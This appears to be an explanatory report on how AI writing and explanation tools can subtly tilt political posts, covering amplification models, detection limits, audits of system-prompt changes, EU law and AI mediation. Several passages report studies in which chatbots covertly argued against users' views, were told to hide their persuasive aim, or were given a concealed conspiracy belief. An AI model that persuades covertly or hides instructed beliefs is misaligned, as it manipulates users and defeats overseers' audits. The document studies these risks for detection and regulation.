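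The Friedkin-Johnsen version of the argument is better than one based on scale alone because it includes a mechanism, a formula and the conditions under which the effect would shrink instead of grow, so an experiment could prove it wrong. Tsirtsis and colleagues have shown that amplification is possible, but whether it happens is still an open question.

### What eight weeks with a biased chatbot can tell us

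The eight-week field experiment by Kalla and colleagues comes closest to a long-term test. Their chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy and moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. One comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, and another used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

That single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question with two possible answers, the covert chatbot's effect was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation's to a shift of 21. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on users in ordinary life.

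Like a biased rewriting tool, the covert chatbot in the experiment gave small doses of slant, during everyday use, to people who hadn't come to debate politics. Anyone who expects subtle slants to build up over weeks has to explain why these built up so little. Exposure may have been too low, since few people often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If so, low exposure would also limit the effect of slanted posts, except on people whose feeds are full of politics.

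The comparison is weak in other ways. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The chatbot supplied arguments, but an edited post may contain no new reason and influence readers only by making other people seem surer than they are. The post also comes from someone the reader may know and trust. The chatbot pushed each person away from their own view, so people on opposite sides moved in opposite directions, whereas the AI in the network model pushes everyone towards the same point.

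*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, so the message still had about two thirds of the effect. But the model wrote those messages to persuade, and a post that is only slightly livelier than its author intended would presumably have much less effect.

The chatbot experiment also treated people one at a time. Their friends weren't talking to the same biased system, so they couldn't reinforce its effect. At best, the experiment measures the initial shift in opinion. In the worked example, the final shift is 2.7 times the shift after the first round. If eight weeks of slanted posts shifted opinions as much as the covert chatbot did, and the network behaved as in that example, an initial shift of 1 percentage point would grow to a little under 3. That could decide a close referendum, but the 2.7 multiplier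 assumes a stubbornness of 0.3. At 0.7, the multiplier is only about 1.4.

There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuaded people as well in the world as in studies, the effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. The paper reports no evidence of such effects. This counts against claims that deliberate campaigns have large effects, but a drift of 2 or 3 points on one topic, with no campaign behind it, would be much easier to miss.

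### An experiment on a real network

Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on an online platform. To test amplification, the study would have to randomise whole communities, because if connected users were in different groups, each group's posts would influence the other. One set of communities would have the platform's usual writing tool, a second would have a version that researchers had corrected until its edits no longer favoured a side, and a third would have no tool. This design would remove an existing bias rather than add one, which is easier to defend ethically.

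Researchers would track readers who never use the tool, since any change in their opinions must have reached them through other people's posts. The researchers would survey these readers privately before the study, several times during it and some months afterwards, asking both what they think and what they believe others think. If readers' estimates of other people's opinions moved but their own views didn't, the model would be wrong to assume that perceived opinion changes belief. If their views moved quickly and then levelled off below the average shift in the posts, people would be too stubborn for the network to amplify the bias. If the network did amplify it, readers' views would keep shifting after the first weeks and end up moving further than the tool had moved the posts.

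The study should cover several topics, including one, such as atheism, where models tend to push the other way. This would help researchers distinguish the tool's effect from a general change in mood. The study would also have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 0.034 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 13,600 people in each. Asking for opinions beforehand reduces that number, but randomising communities instead of individuals raises it, probably by a lot. Only a platform, or researchers working with one, could run such a study.

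## Why this influence is harder to detect than deepfakes and disinformation

Disinformation is false material that someone spreads on purpose. Investigators usually expose disinformation and deepfakes by finding a false claim, a fake author, a manipulated file or a coordinated campaign. An AI-edited post can lack all four, because the slant may exist only as an average over hundreds of messages. A reader who sees one of those messages has almost no evidence of the slant. Auditors who can run the tool themselves have a much better chance of detecting it, and the company that operates the tool has a better chance still.

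### Signs that a slanted message may lack

Fact-checkers can only check statements that could be false. When an AI changes "AI might be a useful tool" to "AI is a useful tool", it produces a firmer opinion, which no document can refute. Summaries and contextual claims do state facts, but a summary can mislead through omissions, and Grok can support one side of the abortion debate with accurate research findings. AI tools also make plain errors, but correcting them would not necessarily make the summaries less slanted.

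Investigators expose a fake account by showing that its owner doesn't exist or is someone else. This method doesn't work on a post edited with AI, because its author is real. If a reporter asked, the author would sincerely confirm the post, since people who write with AI seldom notice its influence. The method doesn't work on Grok's explanations either, because readers know that Grok wrote them.

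The person in a deepfake can deny the event, and reporters can look for the original footage. An AI-edited post has no public original, and the draft survives only if the writer or the platform kept it.

Coordinated accounts are detectable because they post the same text, act at the same times or share an operator. People who use the same writing tool show none of these signs. They don't know one another, they argue for both sides, and they have only the software in common.

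### How many posts it takes to find a slant

Suppose an AI tool's edits move posts on one topic towards "in favour" by an average of 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 42% of the edits move a post the other way, so comparing one draft with its edit reveals very little about the tool.

An auditor who has both the drafts and the edits can average the changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

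*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.04)² ≈ 200 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Without the drafts, an auditor has to compare edited posts with other people's unedited ones. Opinions differ more between people than between two versions of one post, so suppose the standard deviation is now 0.3. The formula also doubles, because both averages are uncertain:

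*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 / 0.04)² ≈ 880 posts in each group

An auditor without drafts needs a larger sample, but a worse problem is that people who use the tool may already hold different opinions from people who don't. If users favour the proposal by 0.04 more to begin with, a neutral tool will look biased, however many posts the auditor collects. The auditor could reduce this problem by following the same people before and after a tool disappears, as LinkedIn's rewriting button did in 2026, although news events might change their opinions in the meantime.

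A single reader can't see the shift. Even someone who could score posts perfectly would be right only about 53% of the time when guessing from one score whether a post came from the edited or the unedited group. Reading hundreds of posts wouldn't help much, because the reader doesn't know what the average would have been without the AI.

### What provenance marks and detectors can tell

One way to identify AI text is to mark it when a model produces it. The mark can be a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, or a signed credential, which records where the content came from. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) points out that these methods need the cooperation of AI companies or platforms, and that editing and paraphrasing can weaken them. Even a perfect mark would show only that an AI took part, and it could be the same whether the AI corrected a comma in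 a post or reversed the opinion it expressed.

Detectors look for traces in the finished text, and they are now very good at recognising documents written entirely by a model. In the 19 evaluations that *IdeaLens* (2026) brings together, the best detector identified 98.9% of such documents on average, and Pangram's detector identified 97.3%.

Text that AI has only edited has been harder to detect. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors on human texts that language models had polished. After minimal polishing by GPT-4o, the detectors labelled between 10% and 75% of the texts as AI-generated, depending on the detector. Many also failed to distinguish light polishing from heavy polishing. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, flagged 10.07% of texts when the AI was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.59% when it was told to change 75%.

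Newer detectors trained on edited text do much better. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that text a model writes from scratch has a more varied vocabulary than human writing, while editing changes that variety only slightly and mainly lowers the share of content words. A classifier using 14 stylistic features was therefore poor at distinguishing edited from human text. EditLens, a detector built for edited text, caught 91% of the edited documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. However, the documents were long English texts, and the prompts asked for changes to 30%, 50% or 70% of each, far more than a proofreader would change.

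Even at that accuracy, a detector can't fully replace knowing which posts an AI edited. Suppose the tool edited 100 of 1,000 posts. The detector flags 91 of the edited posts and 45 of the 900 unedited ones, so a third of the flagged posts are false alarms. If an auditor compares flagged with unflagged posts, the false alarms reduce the measured difference from 0.04 to about 0.026, and the auditor needs about 2,000 posts in each group instead of 880.

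Social media posts are also much shorter than the documents in that test. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that detection becomes less accurate as posts get shorter. Zhou and Zhan tested 14 detector set-ups on short posts about disasters, and none did noticeably better than guessing. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms rare, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the AI posts. A detector they adapted to disaster posts did better, but relied heavily on surface features such as hashtags, links and length. The AI posts in this test were entirely machine-written, and the researchers classed posts as human-written if an AI had only proofread them.

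Other developers also choose not to flag AI edits. The demonstration version of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific writing, groups AI-polished text with human text and reports only what it judges fully AI-generated. This protects authors who used AI to fix their English and makes sense if the aim is to catch fake papers, but anyone using it to look for slanted edits would miss nearly all of them.

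*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed detector for edits, which estimates whether an AI changed each word and how substantially. The overall score is the share of edited words multiplied by the average strength of the edits. It stayed near 0.01 for essays that people had revised themselves and averaged 0.594 for AI-edited versions of the same essays.

The score measures how much an AI edited a text, not the direction in which the meaning changed. Claude Haiku reversed the meaning of a student's sentence about self-driving cars by changing only a few words, so the essay's score could stay low. A faithful paraphrase of the whole essay would score much higher. Deletions can also go undetected because the training data have labels only for words that remain in the edited text. If an AI deletes "perhaps", no word is left to label.

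### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies moved by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, but it had no detectable effect on persuasion compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% interval −1.73 to 1.96).

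In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive purpose. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested had a similar effect and did not significantly lower people's trust in AI overall.

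In the chatbot experiment, at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information. This explanation fits Gallegos and colleagues' messages less well, because only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written them. But those messages had no named author and covered subjects on which few people have firm views. An "edited with AI" note on a friend's post about abortion might have a different effect. It might also lower readers' opinion of the friend without showing them what the AI had changed.

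Disclosing a writing tool's instructions helps when they tell it to persuade. If the tool favors one side by accident, the company has no such instructions to disclose. It could tell users that the tool tends to make posts about gun control more supportive of it, but only after someone had measured that tendency.

### Whether deepfakes are easier to catch

Good deepfakes fool people too. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were equally confident about both. *DF26* (2026) reports that people identified only 25.2% of the clips from one recent video generator as fake. A meta-analysis summarised in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) found that brief training improves detection only modestly.

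People can learn to recognise AI-written text if someone tells them when they are wrong. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants who got immediate feedback became more accurate, while those without it made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. This training works because each pair has a right answer. It can't teach people to spot an average shift of 0.04 across many posts, because there is no right answer about whether any single post is part of that shift.

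Readers are therefore unreliable judges of both. The main difference is that an investigator can show that a single video is fake, whereas a slanted writing tool produces no single post that anyone could debunk in this way. The video generator that fooled most people in *DF26* was among the easier ones for software to recognise, and once an analyst has shown that a video is fake, the finding applies to every copy.

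An AI writing tool is in one respect easier to investigate than someone who makes deepfakes, who can switch generators or disappear. The tool stays on the platform, and an auditor with access can send it as many drafts as it takes to get statistically reliable results. Tsirtsis and colleagues found the biases they report in much this way from outside the companies, using models that anyone can run or pay to use and the template published for Grok's explanations. The slant is much harder to detect from published posts alone.

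### Monitoring a tool for changes

An audit describes a tool on the day of the test, but a company can change the system prompt the next day. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) propose a way to detect such changes from outside, adapting a test that Levin and colleagues designed to identify stolen system prompts.

The auditor asks a model the same set of questions on a topic several times, then repeats the process later. Software computes an embedding of every answer, averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times, recalculating the similarity each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the auditor investigates.

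Kröger and Barkett tried this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the altered system prompt instructed the model to adopt a belief in a conspiracy theory and not to mention it. Although the auditors asked only general political questions, the test was correct at least 98% of the time. They also compared Grok 4's long published prompt with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the test was correct in all 50 comparisons.

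The test can detect that something has changed, but not in which direction. Even a spelling mistake in the system prompt can trigger it, so a person or a separate scoring method has to determine whether the change matters. The test also needs an unbiased starting point. If monitoring of Grok's explanations had begun after the line about "mainstream narratives" was added, the test would have detected no change.

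Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An auditor who tested 13 topics every week at the 5% significance level could expect about 34 a year even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make small shifts easier to miss.

### What X's released code reveals

A company could also let outsiders read its software. X has published much of the code that selects posts for its "For You" timeline, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision behind a user's timeline back to the component that makes it, ignoring old code that is no longer used. They found 13 dead ends, where working code depends on something missing from the release.

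This code ranks posts and doesn't rewrite them, but it can now use Grok. When X switches the feature on, the system attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, how much it resembles "slop" and whether its politics are left, right or neutral. Filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam or violent. The release shows where the system uses these labels but doesn't include the prompts or definitions behind them, so outsiders can't check whether Grok labels one side's posts as spam more readily than the other's.

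According to a comment in the code, the political label is used only to track metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They did find code, turned off by default, that can record how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer received. The release doesn't show whether X keeps such records or what it does with them.

The code also leaves out the numbers that matter most for ranking. It contains 30 weights for engagement such as likes and replies, all set to zero until X supplies the real values. An auditor can see which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not how much each kind affects ranking. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code. The audit doesn't cover the rewritten system X released in January 2026.

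X published a few lines of instructions for "Explain this post", so outsiders could find the line responsible for most of the tilt. It published the code surrounding Grok's timeline labels but not the instructions, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. Even with the instructions, auditors would need a sample of the labels X has stored, because Grok might label the same post differently on a second attempt.

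A platform needs none of these workarounds to check its own writing tool. It can keep the drafts, the edits and a record of which edits users accepted, and a tool with millions of users would easily produce 200 pairs on a topic. The platform could also withhold the tool from a random group and see whether their posts differ. It would still need a scoring method that people had checked, and a reason to run the check. Giving outsiders users' private drafts would be a serious intrusion, but a platform could publish the average shift for each topic without releasing any drafts.

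## What the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act cover

European Union law could give a platform a reason to check its writing tool. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models they are built on. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X and LinkedIn.

Suppose a platform of this size offers a button that improves posts. On average, its edits make posts about gun control more supportive of it, though nobody at the company intended this or knows about it. Neither law forbids this. The AI Act mainly requires companies to disclose that an AI was involved. The DSA requires large platforms to look for certain harms to society, but it is debatable whether this shift in opinion counts as one.

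### Marking and disclosure

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark. It exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter a text or its meaning. In *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission treats spelling and grammar correction and minor polishing as exempt, but not summaries or rewriting that changes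 a text's style, structure and meaning. Output from LinkedIn's old rewriting button would probably have needed a mark, while output from the proofreader that replaced it probably doesn't.

Some edits are hard to classify, because deleting "might" strengthens a claim, and even a grammar correction can reverse an argument, as Claude Haiku's did. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so a company that relies on the exemption should know how often its tool changes what people meant. It could find out by comparing drafts with the edited versions, which could also show whether the edits tend to favor one side. Article 50 doesn't require companies to measure this, and a mark on the text doesn't show it.

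Article 50(4) requires a disclosure that readers can see, but for text it applies only to what is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission reads this broadly enough to include political opinions, so a public post about gun control could qualify. Whoever uses the AI (the "deployer") must make the disclosure, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. A nurse who posts about gun control in her free time therefore doesn't have to disclose that she used AI, but a lobbyist who does so for work might.

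The platform isn't a deployer when it only passes on other people's posts. If it supplies the writing tool under its own name, it is the tool's provider and has to mark the output. The guidelines also say that a news summary doesn't count as published if only the person who requested it can see it. By that logic, Grok's private explanations of posts would fall outside Article 50(4) too.

Even a professional doesn't have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance, including the facts, rather than just click "accept". The exemption lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off. Such a review should catch a reversed argument, but it could still let a slight slant through, because an editor may reasonably approve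 each of a hundred articles that all lean slightly the same way.

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

### Duties of model providers and election systems

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to tell developers who build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. A tendency to shift people's opinions while editing text seems to be such a limitation, but Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether providers have to test for it or disclose it.

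Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that tilted edits would count as a systemic risk, though they note that the Act's preamble gives "harmful bias" with risks to societies as one example. Another obstacle is that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12b, which are far below the threshold, also tilted posts.

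These duties would also miss a bias that arises after the developer releases the model. One line in X's instructions to Grok caused most of the bias in its explanations, and an evaluation of the model without that line might have found nothing wrong.

Annex III, point 8(b), of the AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing" an election, a referendum or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias and enable human oversight. According to White & Case, the AI Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III.

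The imagined writing button wouldn't qualify, because its purpose is to improve posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the Act could apply if research established a causal link between such tools and voting. That seems doubtful, because the current wording depends on a system's intended use, and proof that the button changed votes wouldn't show that it was intended to. Such proof would still be a strong argument for amending the annex.

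### Whether a tilt affects "civic discourse"

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse and elections. This duty applies whether or not anyone intends those effects. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and Article 37 requires them to pay for independent audits.

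Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a legal gap remains. They accept that biased edits could harm free expression, civic discourse and voting, but say that nobody has yet established a causal link. They also doubt that judges would treat the edits as a systemic risk, because making a post livelier neither violates human rights nor counts as disinformation, which must be false or misleading. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar on the team, said the law "has yet to catch up with" AI mediation as a way of influencing opinion.

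The contrary reading starts from the wording of Article 34, which lists civic discourse separately from illegal content and doesn't require any statement to be false. The Commission's AI Act guidelines refer to negative effects on civic discourse "including through disinformation", which implies that disinformation isn't the only cause. It also doesn't matter that the tilt is legal, because Article 34 obliges platforms to examine lawful features as well as unlawful content.

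A case against TikTok supports this reading. On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the concern is the feed's repeated recommendation of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The harm comes from the sequence, even if each video would be harmless alone. A tilt spread over thousands of posts is similar in this respect, although the TikTok case is about users' well-being rather than political debate. TikTok can still contest the finding.

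The two readings require different evidence. Under the narrow reading, someone has to show that a tool changed public debate or votes, which would take something like the randomised study of whole communities that is needed under Tsirtsis and colleagues' model. Under the broad reading, a harm only has to be foreseeable. Relevant evidence would include a measured bias in the live tool, the number of people who use it, the share of its edits they accept and some reason to expect readers to respond. The platform holds most of this information.

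The broad reading is more convincing for the duty to assess than for the duty to act. A platform can't know that a tilt is negligible until it has assessed it. But a measure under Article 35 must be proportionate, which depends on how much harm the tilt does. Nobody has measured its effect on readers' opinions on a real platform, and the eight-week experiment with a covertly biased chatbot found very little change. Another problem with the broad reading is that if every feature that might move opinion slightly were a systemic risk, platforms would have to assess even headline sizes and emoji menus.

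The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, cites millions of scam advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times. It treats Meta's inadequate assessment of the risk as a separate failing from its weak measures against the scams. A complaint about a writing tool could take the same form, but its evidence would be much weaker because it would have no comparable count of victims.

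### The fine on X and the Grok investigation

X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, in December 2025. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that one reason was that regulators considered the platform's blue checkmarks deceptive. The legal journal eucrim lists two others, an inadequate archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers effective access to public data, which Article 40(12) requires. None of these breaches concerned AI, but the last affects anyone using published posts to study a tilt.

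X has contested the fine in the EU's General Court while changing its practices. In July 2026, the Commission approved the company's plan to comply with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

A second case, which deals with Grok directly, followed an outcry over users who had Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being as the risks under investigation, but doesn't mention civic discourse. The Commission is also examining whether X should have submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

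That investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, the consequences would extend beyond images, because X also uses Grok to give contextual information on posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). X would then find it hard to leave that function out of its next assessment of risks to civic discourse.

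Even with a decision on these grounds, a change like the one that slanted Grok's explanations might escape review. The special report is for new functions with a critical impact on a platform's risks, and a company could easily treat one new sentence in a system prompt as routine maintenance. The next annual assessment might come months later.

### What different remedies would catch

Lawmakers could require several kinds of safeguard, and platforms could adopt them voluntarily. The table compares how they would work against an unintended tilt.

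| Remedy | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing system prompts | Instructions that cause a slant, such as the line in Grok's template | Bias from training, or a live prompt that differs from the published one |
| Testing pairs of drafts and edits | An average tilt on each tested topic, whatever its cause | Untested topics and effects on readers |
| Giving researchers access to data | A tilt in the posts people really publish | Changes made after the data were collected |
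| Showing writers each edit | A reversed or exaggerated sentence | A tilt made up of edits that each look acceptable |
| Offering a choice of models | A slant peculiar to one model | A slant that most models share |

Paired tests fit the imagined case best because they don't require evidence of intent or a theory about where the bias came from. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists testing and adapting algorithms among the measures a platform can take, so on the broad reading the Commission could ask for such tests without a new law.

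A rule would need to specify how much tilt is acceptable, since no test can prove that a tool has none. Suppose the limit is 0.02 in either direction on the scale from 0 to 1, and that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2. For a perfectly balanced tool to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is within the limit, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 860 pairs

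for each topic. That is a small number for a large platform, which could repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt. The harder part would be agreeing on scoring software that doesn't mistake warmth for support.

If a tool failed, the company could try to correct it with a counteracting instruction. It would then have to test the tool again, because such a correction can overshoot. The conservative statements added to Gemma's system prompt sometimes did so on abortion.

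Publishing prompts takes less effort, and it made the audit of Grok's explanations possible. It would reveal less about the writing button, because the models in the editing experiments tilted posts even when their instructions favoured no side. Current law also doesn't clearly require platforms to publish prompts. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, which rank posts rather than rewrite them.

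Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators demand an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work, and lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. Researchers shouldn't have to prove harm beforehand, since the purpose of access is to detect and understand these risks. But a platform could read "civic discourse" narrowly and argue that a writing tool is outside the scope of the request. Users' unpublished drafts would also need strong privacy protection.

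Showing writers each edit the AI makes helps them more than it helps readers. It would probably reveal a reversal of the writer's meaning, but writers who accept most AI text even after a warning may overlook smaller shifts. Letting people choose between models has a precedent in Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. But if people chose the model closest to their own politics, the overall political tilt might shrink while posts on each side became more extreme.

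### Free expression and the meaning of neutrality

A regulator that decides how far a tool may shift political posts also gains some influence over political speech. A government could use that power to define its own position as the neutral one. Companies threatened with fines might make their tools refuse contested topics or soften strong opinions, which would also distort debate. Article 34 includes freedom of expression among the rights it protects, so a platform would also have to consider how its countermeasures affect speech.

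A writing tool can avoid most of this difficulty by using the user's own draft as the standard. It should keep the opinion as strong as it is in the draft unless the user asks for a change. Nobody then has to decide what the correct view of gun control is, and users can still request a fiercer post. "Improve" would remain ambiguous, so the button might need to offer a choice between a clearer post and a more forceful one.

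Explanations of posts have no such baseline. If one side of a debate makes more false claims, an accurate explainer will contradict that side more often, and a rule requiring equal treatment would favor the side that makes more of them. Someone has to judge which context is relevant and which evidence is sound. For explanations, it seems safer to require companies to publish their instructions and test results than to let a regulator prescribe the balance.

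The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA's duty to assess risks to civic discourse. Cook and Chan report that in September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have its EU fine annulled, while a Commission spokesperson defended the EU's "sovereign right" to protect its citizens through legislation. An American law requiring neutral AI edits would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's curation of posts as expression and rejected the idea that government may alter it to achieve a better ideological balance. That reasoning applies less clearly to an AI rewrite, because the rewrite appears under the user's name and the company may never have meant to express anything.

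## What AI mediation does to democratic debate

Some researchers have built AI mediators to help people who disagree about politics. One of these, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, writes a statement on behalf of a group. Its developers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

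### How the Habermas Machine works

The members of a group never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion, and the rest of the process takes about ten more:

1. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
2. A smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
3. Software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and selects a winner. The machine repeats these steps to produce several winning statements.
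4. The members rank those statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the group's favourite.
5. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original and the best revision.

The simulated election compares statements in pairs, so near-copies of a popular statement don't split its vote. Comparing statements in pairs doesn't by itself protect a minority. In a group split three to two, a one-sided statement would win if the model predicted that all three members of the majority would rank it first.

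Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how much each side's opinions contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore gave dissenters slightly more influence than their share of the group.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, they chose one person at random to mediate, trained that person, and promised a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after adjustment for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

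The researchers measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A four-to-one split scores 60 points, and a three-to-two split scores 20. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, roughly the effect of one person in every five groups joining the majority. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

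Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views wasn't enough. The comparison doesn't show whether the machine works better than a conversation, because neither set of groups had one. Opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

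Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the left, which could mean the machine was slanted. The fifth was towards greater support for encouraging national pride. Groups whose statements leaned further towards a position did not move significantly further towards it, which is some evidence against a slant. But the estimated effect was slightly positive, and the assembly had no unmediated groups discussing the same nine questions for comparison, so the slant of the statements could still have had a small effect.

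### Agreement without discussion

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the machine leaves out deliberation. Participants write opinions and rate statements in private, and never have to justify a view to someone who rejects it. He also argues that the developers misread Habermas, who requires people to be open to agreement but not to reach it. If a process succeeds only when it produces an agreed text, discovering that two positions are irreconcilable counts as a failure.

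Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. The results partly support them, because most groups still had members on both sides at the end. But the developers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and people might endorse a vague statement because it avoids the dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up by members of the same team, acknowledges that in large groups this could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

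Palomo Hernández's other main objection is to how the developers set the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples they had written, and they removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. That was a reasonable precaution in an experiment, but a real assembly that did the same would let a company decide what citizens may debate. He concedes that participants could choose their own questions, so this problem is easier to fix than the lack of discussion.

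### Suggestions in political conversations

In a lighter form of mediation, people still talk to each other, but an AI suggests ways to reword their messages. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three alternatives to a message before they sent it. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and the third was more polite. The writer could accept or edit an alternative, or send the original.

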